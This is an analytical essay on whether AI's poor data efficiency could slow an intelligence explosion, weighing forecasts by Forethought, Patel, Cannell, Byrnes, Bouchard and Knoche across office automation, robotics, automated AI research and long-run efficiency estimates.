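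Today's methods might need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. Forethought replies that AI researchers would first invent a learning method at least as data-efficient as a person's. If 1,000 people in each job then wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, the AI would have about 300 years of experience of that job. Learning methods usually transfer well to new domains, even though the AI's skills at one job might transfer poorly to another. For example, AlphaZero mastered both chess and Go with the same method, and engineers designed the Transformer for text but later used it for images and sound.

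These examples are all methods that succeeded, so they may make transfer look easier than it is. EfficientZero V2 used one method for every Atari game but did very badly at some. Transformer reports in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that AI will probably need new paradigms to solve data efficiency, although optimists such as Davidson expect that to happen quickly. Other critics argue that better learning can't help where the data doesn't exist and nobody can tell whether an attempt succeeded. For instance, a plan to prevent the next financial crisis is hard to grade.

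Forethought's reply also assumes that the explosion has already produced the new learning method. The other three bottlenecks could stop the explosion itself.

The amount of training data has grown exponentially, and that can't continue for long. Forethought answers that better software achieves the same ability with less computation and less data, and that researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. This is only partly convincing, because some new methods, like the Transformer, only show their advantage in large training runs. Forethought accepts that this could prevent an explosion from accelerating, but counts it as a shortage of computation instead of data. Forecasts of timing should include this limit however it is classified.

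Better data currently comes mostly from human experts, who will be less help once AI surpasses them. An AI would then have to create better examples than any it had seen, perhaps by thinking for a long time about each one. It could also practise on problems whose answers are easier to check than to find, such as factoring a large number. Forethought expects progress to slow when AI passes the human level, but to keep accelerating afterwards because every later step is harder by about the same factor. For example, two successive steps that would have taken four months and one month might instead take six months and six weeks.

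That conclusion depends on the factor staying about the same. If the first step took 1.5 times as long and the next took six times as long, each would last six months and progress would not accelerate. This could happen if checking the work becomes harder as it moves further beyond what people understand. Forethought also mentions the opposite possibility. If data has been getting steadily harder to improve as it approached the human level, past trends already include that slowdown, and progress could speed up once AI passes that level.

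The last bottleneck is what Forethought calls the "paradigm tax". Models understand the Transformer well partly because people have written millions of tutorials, answers and programs about it. If an AI invented a replacement, there would be almost nothing to read about it, so a model that learns slowly might understand the new design less well than the old one. The AI could write its own tutorials and programs, but that takes time and computation. Forethought expects developers to accept this extra work at first, then improve their learning methods until it is no longer needed.

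One reader objected that researchers need good judgement about which ideas to try, and must keep updating it from very few examples as their field changes. If so, an intelligence explosion might be impossible until AI can learn from about as few examples as people do. This objection is serious because data efficiency would then be a requirement for starting the explosion, whereas Forethought expects it to be one of the results.

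Forethought would be surprised if data made the explosion take more than twice as long. It presents this as a judgement and doesn't derive it from a model.

### Automating office work

For common office tasks, the better measure for forecasting automation is the cost of a completed task, including failed attempts and checking, compared with a worker's pay. Neither energy nor the number of examples is the resource most likely to stop automation, because developers can buy both.

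Tasks that depend on one firm's private knowledge are different, because the firm may refuse to share it. A developer could offer more for the data than the firm expects to earn from it, or train a model that only that firm may use. Forethought thinks such deals will usually work, but gives an example in which they fail. Three sandwich companies each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry earns $9, but if only two sell, it earns $5 and the third company gets $4 of that. When all three sell, at least one of them gets no more than $3, so that company would earn more by refusing to sell. Forethought isn't sure how realistic the example is.

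Greater data efficiency would help AI automate work because an AI could learn from a single consenting firm, or by watching one employee. Forethought guesses that AI would automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion. Patel is more cautious about the near term and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than now, largely because AI makes them more productive.

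### Robotics

Data efficiency matters more for robots, because real practice can't run faster than real time and mistakes break things. For common movements, spending money on more robots helps by collecting practice faster. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would collect a million hours in 50 days. But by Patel's account, millions of hours haven't been enough for open-ended work. Having more robots also wouldn't make it acceptable to let patients fall so that robots can learn to catch them.

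Simulation and video can replace some of this practice. Dreamer 4 needed few recorded actions to learn Minecraft's controls because it also had plenty of video. It is still uncertain whether the same approach works for a robot hand handling wet laundry, since video doesn't show how hard the fingers press. The most useful measure is therefore the number of hours of real practice a robot needs before it does a new task reliably, with simulated practice reported separately.

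Energy matters here too. A 1-kilowatt chip would drain a 2-kWh battery in two hours even if the robot stood still, while a 20-watt brain could run on it for 100 hours. A robot can avoid this drain by sending its data to a computer elsewhere, as long as the connection is fast and works whenever the robot needs it.

### AI doing AI research

According to Patel, developers plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve data efficiency. This plan isn't circular in principle, though another reader of his essay called it that because it relies on systems that learn slowly to discover how to learn quickly. The AI agents in *Auto-Research Arena* had learned from enormous amounts of text, and they still cut the data that a small language model needed by more than half. It is much less clear whether they could find a wholly new learning method.

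Forethought considers data a plausible obstacle at this stage. AI systems have plenty of code to learn from, but few records of how good researchers choose their experiments. Companies could record their own researchers' screens, or let AI systems try more ideas and see which ones work. The second option replaces data with computation. If a person's ideas succeed one time in five and an AI's succeed one time in 50, the AI needs ten times as many experiments for each success. Computation for experiments could then become the main limit on progress, even though the original weakness was slow learning.

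Forethought marks the start of an explosion at the point where a company would make as much progress using only its AI systems as using only its human researchers. It guesses that people and AI together would then supply about ten times as much research effort as people alone. If half of progress depends on effort and the rest on computation, software would improve about three times as fast (10^0.5). AI as a whole would improve about twice as fast, since it also depends on the supply of chips.

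The measure that fits this forecast is the number of useful discoveries per unit of computation spent on experiments. Data efficiency affects it through judgement. The speed and number of copies also affect it, and machines are already ahead on both.

### Progress after human-level AI

Cannell expected slow progress after AI matched people because he thought the brain was already near the limits of hardware. A commenter pointed out that a fast takeoff never depended on the brain's hardware being inefficient. In Yudkowsky's account, an AI makes large gains by finding better algorithms for the computers it already has. Cannell answered that Yudkowsky also expected improvements in code to run out eventually, and that new hardware would then be needed.

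In a rough research note from March 2025, Forethought estimates how far software could improve before that happens. It starts by comparing a person's lifetime of learning, which it puts at 10²⁴ FLOP, with a hypothetical GPT-6 trained with 10²⁹ FLOP. If each operation is equally useful in both, the model is five orders of magnitude less efficient than the person.

Forethought then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain, based on an estimate by Davidson and Houlden. There is room for improvement because people spend little of their lives on focused study, and much of the material they learn from is poor. Biology also limited what evolution could produce, and people can share ideas only through language. This brings the total to 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

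Both parts are very uncertain. The 10²⁹ FLOP was a projection, made before OpenAI had released a model called GPT-6. If human-level AI took only 10²⁷ FLOP, the midpoint would fall to 10. A reader also noticed that the improvements on the brain added up to as many as 14 orders of magnitude, not 12, as Davidson and Houlden had first calculated. Davidson accepted the correction but kept his upper limit of 10 because he suspected that the original total counted some gains twice. When he raised the limit to 16, the chance of more than 15 years' progress in under four months rose from about zero to about 10 percent, but the chance of three years' progress in a year hardly changed.

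A method might provide a gain of 12 orders of magnitude in the largest training runs without making a tiny run produce a capable model. It is hard to believe that a method could cut a 10²⁹-FLOP training run to 10¹⁷ FLOP, which one chip could do in about four minutes. Past measurements mostly track how much less compute developers need to reproduce an old result, so they provide little evidence about gains in what the largest runs can achieve.

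Cannell doubted that so much room exists and thought the brain's algorithms were probably also near the best possible. The commenter replied that machines' lower data efficiency was very weak evidence that nothing could beat the brain. He added that a rat's brain would also look nearly perfect by Cannell's measures, yet people reason far better than rats. Cannell attributed the difference to brain size and language, which lets each person learn from everyone who came before. His explanation partly supports the commenter, since it means better data can bring a huge gain without better hardware.

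A lot of room for improvement doesn't imply rapid progress. At the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, a gain of 12 orders of magnitude would take about 15 years. At 1.5-fold a year, it would take about 68 years. A fast takeoff requires AI to raise the rate of improvement, so the most important measure for this forecast is how fast algorithmic efficiency grows when the supply of chips is fixed.

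Energy becomes more important later. Cannell considered it a tight constraint on superintelligence. Forethought adds about 6 orders of magnitude for better chips and 5 for making more of them with energy captured on Earth. This brings its total to 23, and capturing all of the sun's energy would add another 9. These gains require factories and power plants, so they would probably arrive more slowly than gains from software.

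### Opposed conclusions from one gap

Byrnes, Bouchard and Knoche all accept that machines currently need far more data than people, and they draw very different conclusions from it.

Byrnes thinks the brain uses a much better algorithm that someone could discover. He guesses that human-level AI could then run at human speed on about one consumer gaming GPU, and that the same GPU could train it from scratch. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* explores a similar scenario, in which training takes far less computation than most people imagine and researchers can test new versions very quickly.

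Byrnes relies more on estimates of the brain's computation than on its data efficiency, and his guess is very sensitive to those estimates. Suppose the GPU sustains 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If the brain runs at 10¹³ FLOP/s, the GPU could repeat 18 years of its computation in less than two years. If the brain runs at Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵, the GPU would need 180 years. Byrnes's guess therefore requires either that the brain's computation is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range or that the algorithm needs much less computation than the brain does.

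Bouchard concludes that human-level AI is not near and puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 0.1 percent. Bouchard takes general intelligence to mean learning quickly when circumstances change, which a large collection of fixed skills cannot replace. Assuming AlphaStar had 60,000 years of practice, Bouchard calculates that it needed more than 2,500 times as much play as a professional StarCraft II player. Knoche's estimate of 13,300 years would reduce this to about 580 times, which is still a large gap.

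The gap supports such a confident date much less strongly. It shows that AlphaStar was missing something, but not how long finding it will take. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems spread to every leading developer's models within about a year, and a better learning method might spread as quickly. Bouchard also wrote before GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, which undermine the claim that AI systems can't adapt to anything unfamiliar without huge amounts of data.

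Byrnes said his view and Bouchard's sounded compatible. Both believe current systems lack something fundamental. They could also both be right that AI will need little computation once someone finds what is missing, so they disagree mainly about how soon that will happen.

Knoche rejects the premise they share. He thinks that differences in priors, network size and training explain most of the gap, and that known methods such as world models and synthetic data could close much of the rest. Since these methods usually save data by using more computation, he thinks training an AGI will probably need at least about 1,000 times the computation that the best consumer GPU can supply. He concludes that AGI needn't be far away, and that governments could still control its development by limiting access to large amounts of computation. He is less sure that they could restrict the use of a finished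 model, which might fit on a consumer GPU even if training it took a data centre.
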